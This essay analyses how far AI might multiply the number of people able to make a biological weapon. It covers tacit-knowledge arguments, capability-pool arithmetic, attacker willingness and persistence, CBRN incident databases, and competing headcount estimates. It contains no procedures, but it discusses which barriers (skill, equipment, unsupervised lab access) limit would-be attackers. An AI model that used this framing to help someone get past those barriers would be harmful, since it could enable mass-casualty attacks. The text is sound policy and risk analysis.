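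The US National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) took a less reassuring view, judging some of the work to be within reach of an individual with fairly common laboratory skills and basic equipment. Such a person works on a far smaller scale than a Soviet institute with hundreds of staff, but is not a novice. This judgment suggests that the capable pool had already grown before chatbots existed, and that its new members were trained biologists.

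Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that people have made the same prediction about every new technology since the 1980s. She argues that new methods need new expertise because machines rarely automate a whole task, leaving users to solve the remaining problems. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 article, also disputes the idea that "de-skilling" has opened biology to malicious amateurs. Both are right that past warnings came too early, but a series of technologies can still gradually remove a barrier that none of them would remove alone.

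Brent and McKelvey (2025), writing for the research organization RAND, make the most direct attack on the tacit-knowledge argument. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create "a false sense of security", and they want to drop the presumption that tacit knowledge is necessary.

Brent and McKelvey start from the usual definition of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher, explains that under this definition, anything someone manages to express is no longer tacit. Brent and McKelvey then break the supposedly inexpressible skill into separate capabilities, such as acquiring materials and carrying out technical procedures, and argue that an AI model could describe each of them in words. They found that three AI models from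 2024 gave accurate guidance in dialogues about laboratory work that ends in a live virus.

Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no formal scientific training but learned difficult chemical work from the internet and solved unexpected problems as he went. They consider his work more complex than the routine manipulations biologists perform on animal viruses.

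The example shows that a persistent amateur can acquire some practical skill without a teacher. But he worked with chemicals, which don't vary as living things do, and he is one success among an unknown number of failures. He also did it without AI. If determination and an internet connection were enough, the capable pool was already larger than the number of trained experts, so AI would multiply it by less.

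The dialogues are evidence about the quality of the advice, but they don't test whether a beginner could follow it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that analysts avoid this problem by defining tacit knowledge as tips that someone could write down. She defines it more broadly, to include habits that experts don't know they have and knowledge that exists only within a team. Finding out whether a list of describable capabilities omits anything important requires testing what beginners can do with it.

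### When other barriers keep the multiplier small

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) place tacit knowledge in a wider argument about the chain that runs from a harmful intention to the release of a biological agent. Information matters mainly at an early stage, and an attacker also needs training, equipment and materials. They found no empirical study that connected access to AI information with success at the later stages. They therefore recommend studying the whole chain, and conclude that even if AI improves access to information, the likelihood of an attack "may remain low". Several of them worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral.

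They also cite the estimate of 30,000 capable people, which Hendrycks and colleagues used as a warning. Whether the number is reassuring or alarming depends on how much AI increases it.

Remaining barriers limit how many people are capable, but not necessarily the factor by which that number grows. In a hypothetical population of 1,000,000, 1 percent have the knowledge to make a certain weapon, and 1 percent of those 10,000 people also have the hands-on skill, so the capable pool is 100. If AI spreads the knowledge to 10 percent of the population but teaches nobody any practical skill, 100,000 people have the knowledge. If skill is independent of knowledge, 1 percent of them also have the skill, so the capable pool grows tenfold to 1,000.

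Further independent barriers make the pool smaller but don't change the proportion by which it grows. If the number of skilled people rose from 100 to 1,000 and only one in ten could also get the materials, the pool would grow from 10 to 100, which is still a tenfold increase.

The result is very different if knowledge and skill go together. People usually acquire both in the same laboratories, so those who lack the knowledge probably lack the skill too. Suppose only 0.1 percent of the 90,000 newcomers have the skill. Those 90 people would increase the pool from 100 to 190.

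| Share of the 90,000 newcomers with the skill | Capable pool | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| 0.1 percent | 190 | 1.9 |
| 1 percent (independent) | 1,000 | 10 |
| 5 percent | 4,600 | 46 |

In general, let k be the factor by which the number of people with the knowledge grows. Let r be the newcomers' chance of having everything else they need, divided by the same chance for the people who already had the knowledge. The multiplier is then

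1 + (k − 1) × r

With k equal to 10, the pool less than doubles only if r is below one-ninth. The objection that other barriers remain therefore holds only if the people AI informs are much less likely than the original group to meet the other requirements. The further knowledge spreads, the stronger this correlation between knowledge and skill must be. If AI informed the entire population, k would be 100. Newcomers a tenth as likely as the original group to have the skill would then add 990 people to the pool, making it nearly eleven times as large.

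The formula also assumes that AI does not change the other barriers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a set of questions for measuring hazardous knowledge in AI models, gives two reasons to doubt this. Automation and outsourcing may lower the equipment and materials barriers in any case, and some kinds of knowledge help people get past them. The effects of lowering separate barriers multiply, so if AI gave ten times as many people the knowledge and its coaching also tripled the share of people with the skill, from 1 to 3 percent, the pool would grow thirtyfold.

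Nobody has measured r, but there are reasons to think it is low for the general public. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a journalist with a doctorate in neuroscience describes getting lost in a database of proteins. The article says that AI models can solve specific problems for people "who know what to ask for". Most people don't know what to ask and have never worked in a laboratory.

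Laboratory technicians, students and scientists in neighboring fields have practical skill and can recognize bad advice, but many have never learned how to make a weapon. A fairly small number of them could account for most of the growth in the capable pool. If the million people included 1,000 technicians with the skill but not the knowledge, informing those technicians alone would raise the pool from 100 to 1,100, even if no other newcomer could make a weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect fewer of them to qualify, because she found that experience with one organism helps little with another.

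Two experts whom Olvera consulted for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* made rough guesses that bear on this group. Matt Sharkey of RAND assumed that about a third of biologists with the right skills and equipment could work out a suitable method from published papers on their own, so the number would triple if AI explained it to the rest. Michael Montague, a biosecurity specialist, started from a broader group and assumed that one in ten had the know-how for one particularly difficult step. On his figures, AI could increase the pool tenfold if all that know-how could be put into words, but would hardly increase it if people can learn the step only by practice.

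## The view that willing attackers are what is scarce

Attacks could stay rare even if AI taught many more people to make a weapon. On this view, willing attackers are scarce, and almost everyone in the larger group of capable people would never attempt an attack.

David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". He answered that most people don't want to commit it. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, and more people have advanced training in biology than 25 years ago. Yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history.

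These figures are good evidence that trained biologists seldom attack, but much weaker evidence about everyone else. Even among biologists, the rarity of attacks may partly reflect inability rather than restraint, if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that most would need years to learn weapons work. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which she thinks makes it hard to tell whether the real barrier is lack of knowledge or something else.

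### Why attackers choose other weapons

The practitioners Olvera interviewed consider biological weapons both difficult and ineffective. An attacker can't time or aim an outbreak, and vaccinating their own side in advance would reveal the plan. For almost any practical goal, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, faster and more predictable. AI helps with those weapons too, so the practitioners think it hasn't yet changed which weapon a rational attacker would pick.

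In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organization GovAI, Righetti (2025) collected arguments on both sides from the literature and expert interviews. He considers only individuals or very small groups who would make a virus to start an epidemic. He notes that most terrorists may want attention for a cause more than they want as many deaths as possible, and that a contagious disease could kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists toward chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person. Terrorists may also distrust untried methods. Al-Qaeda was at first skeptical of the plan for September 11 because of its scale and complexity.

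The best data on how attackers switch weapons come from the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research center at the University of Maryland. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes START's databases of CBRN plots and attacks. Attackers are known to have abandoned 32 CBRN plots, and at least 12 of those led to a plot with conventional weapons. A couple in Britain planned an attack with ricin, a plant toxin, then turned to a bomb. An Islamic State cell in Sydney gave up a chemical plot in 2017 to try to bomb an aircraft. When that failed, the cell went back to a chemical attack, which the authorities stopped.

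The attackers in these cases treated CBRN and conventional weapons as substitutes, as Olvera's interviewees would expect. But the Sydney cell switched in both directions, and people may turn away from CBRN weapons because they are difficult. Binder thinks many successful conventional attackers may have considered a CBRN weapon first, though he can't demonstrate it. If they did, more people are willing to use such weapons than the record shows, and easier methods might keep some of them from switching to conventional ones.

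The argument from substitutes also applies mainly to attackers with limited aims. Someone who wants to kill millions of people has few alternatives, because a bomb or a gun can't do it. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998), a survey of twentieth-century cases, distinguishes people for whom mass killing is the goal from terrorists who use violence as a means. Carus considers groups with that goal uncommon but real. Righetti lists some beliefs that could lead to it, including those of doomsday cults, violent environmentalists and antinatalists, who think it is wrong to bring people into existence. People with such beliefs have already experimented with AI.

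Carus also found "abundant evidence" that some people had wanted to cause mass casualties with biological agents. In his account, they failed because they lacked the capability, which is the reverse of what we would expect if the scarcity view were right.

People who act alone may be especially willing to kill indiscriminately, since they have fewer allies to protect. CNA's *Domestic Terrorism Offender Level Database Life Histories* (2025) found that US domestic terrorists with weaker ties to a group tended to be more lethal. This is only a correlation for terrorism in general, so it can't show that loners would want a CBRN weapon. Righetti cites other research finding that lone attackers usually choose simpler plots. Both findings are consistent with a lone attacker who wants to kill many people and uses whatever method is simple enough.

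### How long attackers persist

Building a biological weapon would take months or years, and most people give up long before that. Righetti estimated how many would-be attackers would continue after a first month of effort. He compared several methods, two of which appear here beside his own estimate.

| Share who would work for at least | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
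| Past bomb plots and biological cases | 46–58% | 37–64% | 5–45% | 5–25% |
| Survey of biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters | about 35% | about 15% | about 5% | about 1% |
| Righetti's estimate | 32% | 16% | 8% | 4% |

From three months on, the number of people still working halves each time the duration doubles. Righetti's range for twelve months is wide, from 2 to 30 percent. The evidence from past cases depends on a researcher's reading of public reports and probably overstates persistence, because plotters who quit after a few weeks seldom made the news. Righetti also looked at how long ordinary people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships, though he concedes these are poor comparisons.

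Some research he cites seems to point the other way. Lone attackers in one study went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and their arrest, and for 80 percent the gap was more than a year. But nobody knows how much of that time they spent preparing, and a person can hold a violent intention for five years while doing very little about it.

AI advice can achieve less when people give up early. In the expert survey, 63 percent of the success expected from science graduates came from the few who would work for at least a year. Righetti therefore thinks AI would make a large difference only if it helped novices succeed within three to six months, which would be hard to do.

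But if AI met that threshold, its effect would be larger because few people persist for long. On Righetti's figures, four times as many people would work for three months as for a year. Shortening a year's work to three months would quadruple the number who stay long enough to finish, even if nobody became more violent.

### What the incident databases show

Evidence on CBRN terrorism is thin. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2021), which introduced an earlier version of the START event database, notes that most scholarship on the subject relies on theory or a handful of famous cases. The database covers ideologically motivated plots since 1990 and draws only on public sources. Righetti used a version with 581 attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon.

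| Type of plot | Attempts | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| By individuals | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Biological | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Biological, by individuals | 48 | 10 | 21% |

Individuals made only 82 attempts worldwide in more than three decades, which supports the view that few people want to carry out such attacks.

Righetti counts a plot as "successful" if the plotters obtained a weapon, while Binder's table of success rates counts every plot that reached an attack or an attempted attack. Neither definition requires that anyone was harmed. The newer version of Binder's data has 593 events, of which 284 reached that stage. Only 65 of those are known to have killed anyone with the CBRN material itself, and the known deaths over 35 years total 546. More than four-fifths of the attacks used chemicals, and 28 used biological agents. Every recorded biological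 attack since 2011 has used a toxin, which is a poison produced by a living thing, rather than an organism that can infect people.

Counts for earlier decades are even smaller. Carus investigated more than 270 alleged cases from the twentieth century. Terrorists were allegedly involved in 54 of them, and he could substantiate 27 of those. Righetti takes a narrower count from the same work, in which terrorists showed interest in biological weapons in 14 cases and acquired an agent in eight. *Biological warfare and bioterrorism*, a teaching text from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, likewise reports that few terrorists have contemplated biological agents, fewer have made a serious effort, and fewer still have tried to use them.

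The few serious efforts show that strong motives did not guarantee success. Leitenberg's *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) identifies two, by Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda. Al-Qaeda worked on biological agents in Afghanistan from 1997 or 1998 until December 2001, but it appears not to have obtained any pathogens or begun laboratory work by the time US forces arrived.

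The table also gives a rough estimate of how much AI could increase successful attacks without creating new attackers. If every recorded individual who tried had succeeded, there would have been 82 successes instead of 21, about four times as many. Biological plots by individuals would have had almost five times as many successes, and all plots together just over twice as many. On these figures, successful attacks could increase tenfold or hundredfold only if more people tried.

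The calculation doesn't work for the worst weapons, because no attacker in the database has caused an epidemic. It also depends on the database including most attempts, which it probably doesn't. A successful attack is hard to miss, but an abandoned plot may leave no trace. As Righetti notes, US state and local authorities have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they handle themselves. The police may also choose not to publicize a case. Other countries disclose less. Chinese authorities have reported 24 events since 1990, 22 of which concern a single group in a single year.

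Ricin shows how large the gap might be. Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, roughly one every three years. Some specialists he spoke to felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin, at least 30 times the public figure. Binder's database of purely criminal cases, most from 2014 to 2023, also suggests an undercount. About 20 of its 71 events involved ricin, though not all took place in the United States.

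This bias weakens the scarcity view. If the true number of attempts by individuals were also 30 times higher, and every success were already public, successes would increase more than a hundredfold if every attempt succeeded. Willing people would then be fairly common, and lack of ability would stop most of them. The specialists' figure is an impression about one toxin, so it can't support this conclusion by itself. Still, anyone who argues for scarcity from the small number of recorded plots has to assume that few plots go unrecorded.

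### Earlier falls in the expertise barrier

Specialist knowledge has become easier to get several times before. If a lack of ability was holding attackers back, attempts should have risen each time. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compares AI with genetic engineering and gene synthesis, and predicts that AI in its current form will not increase the use of biological weapons in the next few years.

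The spread of the internet is the broadest test of this view, because it reached the general public. In the START database, CBRN events increased rapidly in the early 1990s, when few people were online. Events have generally declined since about 2000, while most of the world gained access to the web. The last year with more than ten events was 2017.

Binder traces the peaks in attacks to particular groups: Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 43 percent of the attacks took place during an insurgency. Since 2021, all of them have been in Ukraine and Russia. Attacks have tracked wars and organizations much more closely than the supply of information.

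The number of plots that never reached an attack, by contrast, rose fairly consistently from 1990 to 2005, as the web spread, and then dropped sharply. It rose again from 2008 to 2012 and from 2015 to 2020, when the Islamic State was expanding its operations abroad. Binder thinks these changes reflect periods of stronger law enforcement. The database can't show whether more people were plotting attacks in the years up to 2005 or the police were catching a larger share of them.

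Bomb-making instructions have circulated online for decades, but no count of bomb plots seems to isolate their effect. The closest figures cover jihadist attacks of all kinds in Western countries. Righetti reports that these rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. People inspired by a group but not connected to one carried out half of them. He says terrorism comes in waves, shaped partly by geopolitical events. Bomb-making instructions were available long before this wave began, so they can't explain its timing.

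There is also no reliable yearly count for ricin, another weapon with instructions online. The databases do show which biological weapons people choose. About half of the biological events in the ideological database involved toxins, as did every biological case in the criminal one. Ricin was by far the most common choice among criminals. Amateurs who want a biological weapon seem to pick the ones that look easiest, but this doesn't establish that online instructions increased the total number of people trying.

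At least one kind of attack outside CBRN did multiply quickly. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels rose nearly fiftyfold in two years, from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with 260 more in the first half of 2023. But the cartels already had enemies, money and organizations, and drones are cheap and easy to aim. Attempts can grow very fast when a new weapon suits people who already want to attack, but according to the practitioners, biological weapons suit hardly anyone.

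The spread of genetic engineering since the early 2000s is closer to the AI case, and it has not produced the attacks some officials expected. In January 2005, the US Senate majority leader, Bill Frist, predicted an "inevitable" bioterrorist attack within ten years. Leitenberg questioned whether this was even remotely realistic. By Olvera's count, no fatal bioterrorist attack followed, although the number of people trained in the new methods kept growing.

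This history is only partly relevant to AI. New laboratory methods spread mainly among trained biologists, who may be less likely than most people to attack, whereas AI advice would also reach people without training. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would add that the new methods never made weapons easy for amateurs. If she is right, the lack of attacks is weak evidence of what amateurs would do with a method that worked for them. Nobody has counted the people who tried to misuse genetic engineering and failed, either.

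The databases can't yet show AI's effect. START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* lists its last update as December 31, 2024, so it misses the two years in which AI systems improved most.

### Whether newcomers would be more willing than experts

How much the number of attacks would grow depends heavily on who becomes capable of carrying one out. Amodei and others expect the newcomers to be more dangerous than the existing experts, because educated people seldom have destructive motives. Some of the specialists Righetti interviewed expect the opposite and point to the anthrax letters.

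In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others were infected. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent years researching biodefense for the US Army. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, so the case against him never went to trial.

Leitenberg, writing before the FBI named Ivins as the attacker, considered the 2001 anthrax attack unique. The quality of the material showed what was possible, but he warned that one could infer little from it about international terrorists unless investigators could rule out a link to the US biodefense program. If the FBI was right, there was such a link. Ivins already had the knowledge, practice and access, so an AI adviser would have added almost nothing.

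The case shows that an expert can want to attack, but not that experts are more likely than other people to want to. As Amodei argues, anyone who carries out a difficult attack will be skilled, however willing unskilled people are. Binder found that sophisticated biological plots are extremely rare and confined to criminals with inside access, but this finding has the same limitation.

Righetti gives two reasons why expertise might increase willingness. Biologists are more likely to think of a biological attack, and they have more reason to expect one to succeed. A project that takes three months and has a 20 percent chance of working is more tempting than one that takes a year and has a 1 percent chance. In the survey he used, biosecurity specialists and skilled forecasters rated biologists with laboratory doctorates as far more likely to try than other people. Righetti thinks some of the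 answers were unreasonably high, and settles on a willingness rate for these biologists ten times that of other science graduates.

START's database of individual attackers covers 541 people, including criminals as well as terrorists. Education is known for 148 of them. Of those, 54 had some postgraduate education, 51 had some undergraduate education, and 43 had never been to college. Medicine and pharmacology were the most common fields.

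Of the 148 people in the database whose education is known, 54 had some postgraduate education. If one adult in ten has that much education, a round figure for illustration, highly educated people are about 3.6 times as common in this group as in the adult population. But reporters are more likely to mention a doctorate than the lack of one. If none of the 393 people whose education is unknown had any postgraduate education, the excess disappears. The data are compatible both with highly educated people being several times more likely to attempt such an attack and with their being no more likely than anyone else.

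The deadliest individuals in the database give some support to Amodei's side of the argument. Twelve people carried out attacks that killed five or more, for a total of 203 deaths. All twelve had criminal motives. Only one is known to have had an advanced education, and Binder judges that the others probably did not. People with little training have killed many others when a deadly method was easy to learn.

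The two sides are partly describing different things, since Amodei is concerned with the wish to kill on a large scale and Righetti with the decision to attempt it in a particular way. Someone can want to kill many people and never consider a biological weapon because it looks impossible. If so, much of the experts' higher willingness comes from confidence and familiarity, and a capable AI system would give newcomers both. The gap in willingness would then shrink as the gap in ability did. Righetti makes a modest allowance for this by doubling the willingness rate of people without laboratory doctorates in his scenario with advanced AI.

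Several experts who spoke to Transformer still worried more about a disgruntled postdoctoral virologist with AI than about an untrained person. They were comparing how likely each was to succeed. Even if a single virologist is much more dangerous than a single novice, novices could account for more of the total risk because there are far more of them.

### How willingness could change

Kempkey and colleagues disagree with the scarcity view's assumption that AI does not affect motive. They separate expected harm into the number of attempts, the chance of success and the severity, and judge that AI help with planning will probably raise attempts as well as success, because it brings attacks within reach of more people. They stress that they are judging the direction of the change, not its size. Olvera, who is otherwise reassuring, suggests that large economic shifts could also leave more people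 disgruntled enough to want such a weapon.

Imitation can also raise the number of attempts quickly. *Toxic Terror*, a 2000 book of case studies from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that the FBI recorded one anthrax hoax in 1997 and more than 150 in 1998, after news coverage of a white supremacist microbiologist's arrest had made anthrax famous. After the 2001 letters, the FBI and postal inspectors dealt with thousands of suspicious powders, but no genuine anthrax attack followed.

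The hoaxers copied the part of the attack that anyone could do, which was sending powder. They may have had no wish to kill, and then easier methods would make little difference to them. But some may have sent harmless powder because they had nothing else to send, and we can't tell from the counts how many did. Publicity also doesn't always prompt imitation. Righetti cites research that found no sign that COVID-19 made biological weapons more prominent in the plans of al-Qaeda or the Islamic State, though he cautions that lone attackers may respond differently.

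The record of successful attacks is too short to settle the matter. Olvera counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters. If the years since 1980 are split into two roughly equal periods at the end of 2001, the first has one attack and the second has none. Even if the true rate had been ten times higher in the second period, a single attack would have had about a one in 11 chance of falling in the first. If the rate had only doubled, the chance would have been one in three. The record therefore makes a tenfold rise since 2001 unlikely but can't exclude it, and it is almost no evidence against a doubling. Hoaxes, ricin cases and abandoned plots are much more common, so a change in willingness would probably appear in them first if they were counted consistently.

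## Estimates of how many people could make a dangerous virus

Applying a multiplier requires an estimate of how many people could make the weapon without AI. Most published estimates concern viruses, and they range from fewer than a hundred people in the United States to tens of thousands worldwide. Each starts with a large group, usually people with biology degrees, and removes those who seem to lack something essential. None is based on testing a sample of biologists to see who could do the work.

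### Two counts of American biologists

Matt Sharkey and Michael Montague, the two experts Olvera consulted, each estimated how many Americans could misuse the genome of a virus. Sharkey started with about 100,000 people in academic biology (roughly 40,000 faculty and 60,000 doctoral students). He left out some 45,000 master's students because many of their programs involve no laboratory work. He assumed that 20 to 30 percent of the 100,000 have the right equipment and that about a third of those could work out a method on their own, which leaves 6,000 to 10,000 people. Including private industry could multiply the total by 1.5 to 3, raising it to between 9,000 and 30,000.

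Montague started with 400,000 to 700,000 people because he included technicians and industry scientists. He then assumed that one in ten has the know-how for an especially difficult step, that one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, and that one person in a hundred has long-term, unsupervised access to a laboratory. That leaves 40 to 70 people in the country.

The table compares the two calculations, using the midpoint of each range to work out the last column.

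| Stage | Sharkey (academia only) | Montague | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting group | about 100,000 | 400,000–700,000 | Montague 5.5 times higher |
| Equipment | 20–30% | 10% | Sharkey 2.5 times higher |
| Skill | about a third | 10% | Sharkey 3.3 times higher |
| Unsupervised access | no filter | 1% | Sharkey 100 times higher |
| People remaining | 6,000–10,000 | 40–70 | Sharkey about 150 times higher |

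Nearly all of the gap between Montague's and Sharkey's estimates comes from Montague's filter for unsupervised access. Without it, his total would be 4,000 to 7,000, close to Sharkey's. According to Olvera, the two men disagreed mainly about how hard one laboratory step is and whether anyone would notice unauthorized work. The first disagreement changes the result by a factor of about three, and the second by a factor of a hundred.

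The two totals also measure different things, so they could both be correct. Sharkey counted people who could do the science, while Montague counted people who could do it for months without colleagues finding out. Montague's figure therefore already includes part of what the operational success rate measures.

Neither calculation is precise. Montague multiplied his filters as if they were independent, but people with rare know-how probably work in laboratories that have the equipment for it. If all of them did, the equipment filter would exclude no one and his total would rise to between 400 and 700. Olvera also reports Montague's intermediate figure of 1,000 academics with access, which is more than his filters would leave. Sharkey assumed that three-quarters of his starting group have a basic laboratory skill, but his totals are correct only if everyone with the equipment has that skill.

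The number of people the access filter removes also depends on where an attacker would work. Righetti assumed that an attacker would buy equipment instead of secretly using an employer's, and judged that about 60 percent of American biologists with laboratory doctorates could afford to. The filter therefore removes about 40 percent of candidates in his estimate, compared with 99 percent in Montague's.

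Olvera used the higher of the two experts' figures as a rough guide, although her essays argue that biological weapons are harder to make than most people think.

### Esvelt's worldwide counts

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a cofounder of SecureBio, published two worldwide estimates within a year. In *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, Esvelt (2021) told a US House subcommittee that more than 5,000 people with doctorates could produce most of the known viruses for which detailed instructions exist. He started with the roughly two million doctorates awarded in relevant fields over 30 years, then assumed that one holder in twenty had the right laboratory training and that one in twenty of those was practiced enough to succeed. Technicians and students might roughly double the total.

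Esvelt meant both fractions to be cautious assumptions, and the total is very sensitive to them. If each were one in ten, the total would be 20,000 instead of 5,000.

Eleven months later, Esvelt (2022) put the number of capable people with doctorates at "perhaps 30,000" in *Delay, Detect, Defend*. This time he counted degrees in particular specialties. American universities had awarded about 2,500 doctorates in virology in 20 years, and he thought at least three times as many scientists in neighboring fields had the same skills, for an American total of about 10,000. The United States trains about a third of such scientists, so the worldwide total would be about 30,000.

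The estimate rose sixfold in eleven months because Esvelt changed his assumptions, not because the pool grew that much. The later figure covers only the simplest procedures, and he assumed that everyone with the right degree could follow them, whereas in 2021 he counted only one in twenty of the people with suitable training. The same paper also gives a much lower minimum of more than 1,000 people who could assemble a pandemic virus once someone had identified one.

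Righetti found about 3,000 relevant American doctorates a year, compared with about 500 in another of Esvelt's estimates, and concluded that Esvelt was counting only people who already had all the skills. Righetti started with a broader group. He estimated that 150,000 people in the world have both a laboratory doctorate in biology and enough money, and that 20 percent of them could make a virus as complex as influenza in a working laboratory. This gives 30,000 people, the same as Esvelt's total.

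The 20 percent figure is a judgment on which experts differ widely, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. Some of Righetti's interviewees thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to reproduce a virus outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could manage with online courses. The typical answers in his survey imply that 11 percent of these biologists would succeed. A panel of 12 experts in an earlier study put the figure for highly skilled people at 55 to 75 percent. Those rates imply that between 16,500 and about 112,000 of 150,000 people would succeed.

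Other writers have used similar numbers with less explanation. Halstead states in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that "thousands of people" can already create viruses without AI, but doesn't show how he got this number. The 30,000 that Hendrycks and colleagues cited may come from Esvelt. If so, its meaning has changed, because Esvelt was describing people with the skill to reproduce a known virus by following instructions, not people able to create new pathogens.

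In both papers, Esvelt wrote that nobody had yet identified a virus that would credibly cause a new pandemic, so he did not think that 30,000 people could start one. He told Congress that, as far as anyone knew, no actors had access to such a weapon, but that thousands would have access if researchers identified a suitable virus and published its genome. Because that increase would start from zero, it cannot be expressed as a multiple.

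### CivAI's projection

CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches the public about AI, makes the most explicit claim about growth. In *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats*, Gross reported CivAI's estimates of how many people worldwide could recreate a virus like polio with publicly available tools and resources.

| Year | People who could recreate a virus like polio | Multiplier since 2022 |
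|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30,000 | 1 |
| 2025 | 200,000 | about 6.7 |
| 2028 (projected) | 1.5 million | 50 |

CivAI appears not to have published a method for any of these figures, and Gross doesn't describe one. The starting number is the same as Esvelt's for that year, but neither CivAI nor Gross mentions a connection. The growth is 88 percent a year up to 2025 and 96 percent a year after that. Assuming that the pool nearly doubles every year would give much the same projection, though CivAI may have reached it another way.

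CivAI's cofounder, Lucas Hansen, said that the number grew partly because AI models now work in more languages. He also said that making the virus would still take many challenging steps, including getting laboratory equipment and rare materials. It is therefore unclear whether the 200,000 people could make the virus or could now only understand how to make it. Another expert in the same article, Neil Sahota, said that AI had brought bioengineering within reach of "an ambitious high school student" who had some of the right tools. If even one high school student in a hundred could do this, the pool would already exceed a million people.

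CivAI attributes the whole increase since 2022 to AI, but the pool was already growing before chatbots. In his 2022 paper, Esvelt cited research finding that a typical advance from a leading biology laboratory took five years to reach undergraduates and people with moderate skills, and 12 to 13 years to reach high school students. If the pool would have grown by 10 percent a year without AI, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would have reached about 53,000 by 2028. In CivAI's projection, AI would then have multiplied the pool by 28 instead of 50.

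### Where "tenfold to hundredfold" comes from

No study appears to derive the tenfold to hundredfold range, and its origin is unclear. Esvelt made an early hundredfold claim in a heading of his December 2021 testimony, writing that predicting pandemic viruses would increase the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction "at least a hundred-fold". He didn't show his calculation, but he said the number of people able to produce viruses was hundreds of times larger than the number of nuclear-armed states. With nine such states, his figure of 5,000 scientists would make the ratio about 550. His claim therefore compares two kinds of weapon, and he attributed the increase to published research on viruses, not AI.

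In later warnings about AI, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) and AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) referred to "orders of magnitude" without giving a number. The AI Frontiers piece, a commentary on the virology questions that OpenAI later used to test GPT-6 Astra, contrasts "a few hundred virologists from top virology programs" with the hundreds of millions of people who could get the same skills from AI models. Those numbers give a multiplier of about a million, but only if every user gains a leading virologist's ability. The commentary says that no freely available model could yet do the whole job for someone without expertise.

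The tenfold end of the range has better support. In Righetti's model, the number of people who could make a dangerous virus grows from 89,000 to 981,000 if AI becomes an effective laboratory coach. Montague's assumption about know-how also allows up to a tenfold increase. CivAI's estimate for 2025 is a little lower.

One way to reach the hundredfold estimate is to count the people who might benefit from AI. Righetti estimates that about 20 million people have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and enough money for the equipment, roughly 130 times as many as his 150,000 biologists. If AI raised all these graduates to the biologists' level, and none had been capable before, the number of capable people would grow more than a hundredfold.

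But Righetti estimates that about 1 percent of the graduates, or 200,000 people, could already succeed without AI, which is more than the 30,000 capable biologists. If AI raised every graduate to the biologists' 20 percent, the combined pool would grow from 230,000 to about 4 million, or about 18 times. So if he is right about the 1 percent, even closing the whole gap between graduates and biologists would fall well short of a hundredfold increase. A hundredfold increase among these two groups would require almost no graduates to be capable today.

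CivAI's projected fiftyfold increase is the only published figure that is both about AI and in the upper part of the range. The range is best read as a rough summary of estimates for different tasks, different groups and, in Esvelt's case, a different cause.

### How the starting number changes the multiplier

The ratio of two uncertain numbers can still be reliable if the same error affects both. Suppose Sharkey's method makes the pool look ten times too large, both before and after AI. The errors cancel, so the multiplier is still right. Someone who doubts every headcount in this field could therefore still believe in a tenfold increase.

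The errors cancel only if the method for both counts is the same, and in practice it often isn't. Researchers estimate the number of existing experts from degrees and laboratory experience, but estimate the number of newcomers from the size of the public and what AI might teach them. If N is the number of people who are capable now and U is the number whom AI adds, the multiplier is

1 + U/N

An error in N then directly affects the result. The next table takes a hypothetical 100,000 additional people worldwide made capable by AI and divides that number by each published estimate of how many people are already capable. It multiplies the estimates that cover only the US by three to make them worldwide, since Esvelt puts the US share of such scientists at about a third.

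| Starting estimate | Capable people worldwide before AI | Multiplier if AI adds 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Montague | 120–210 | about 480–830 |
| Esvelt, 2021 | 5,000 | 21 |
| Esvelt, 2022 | 30,000 | 4.3 |
| Sharkey, with industry | 27,000–90,000 | 2.1–4.7 |

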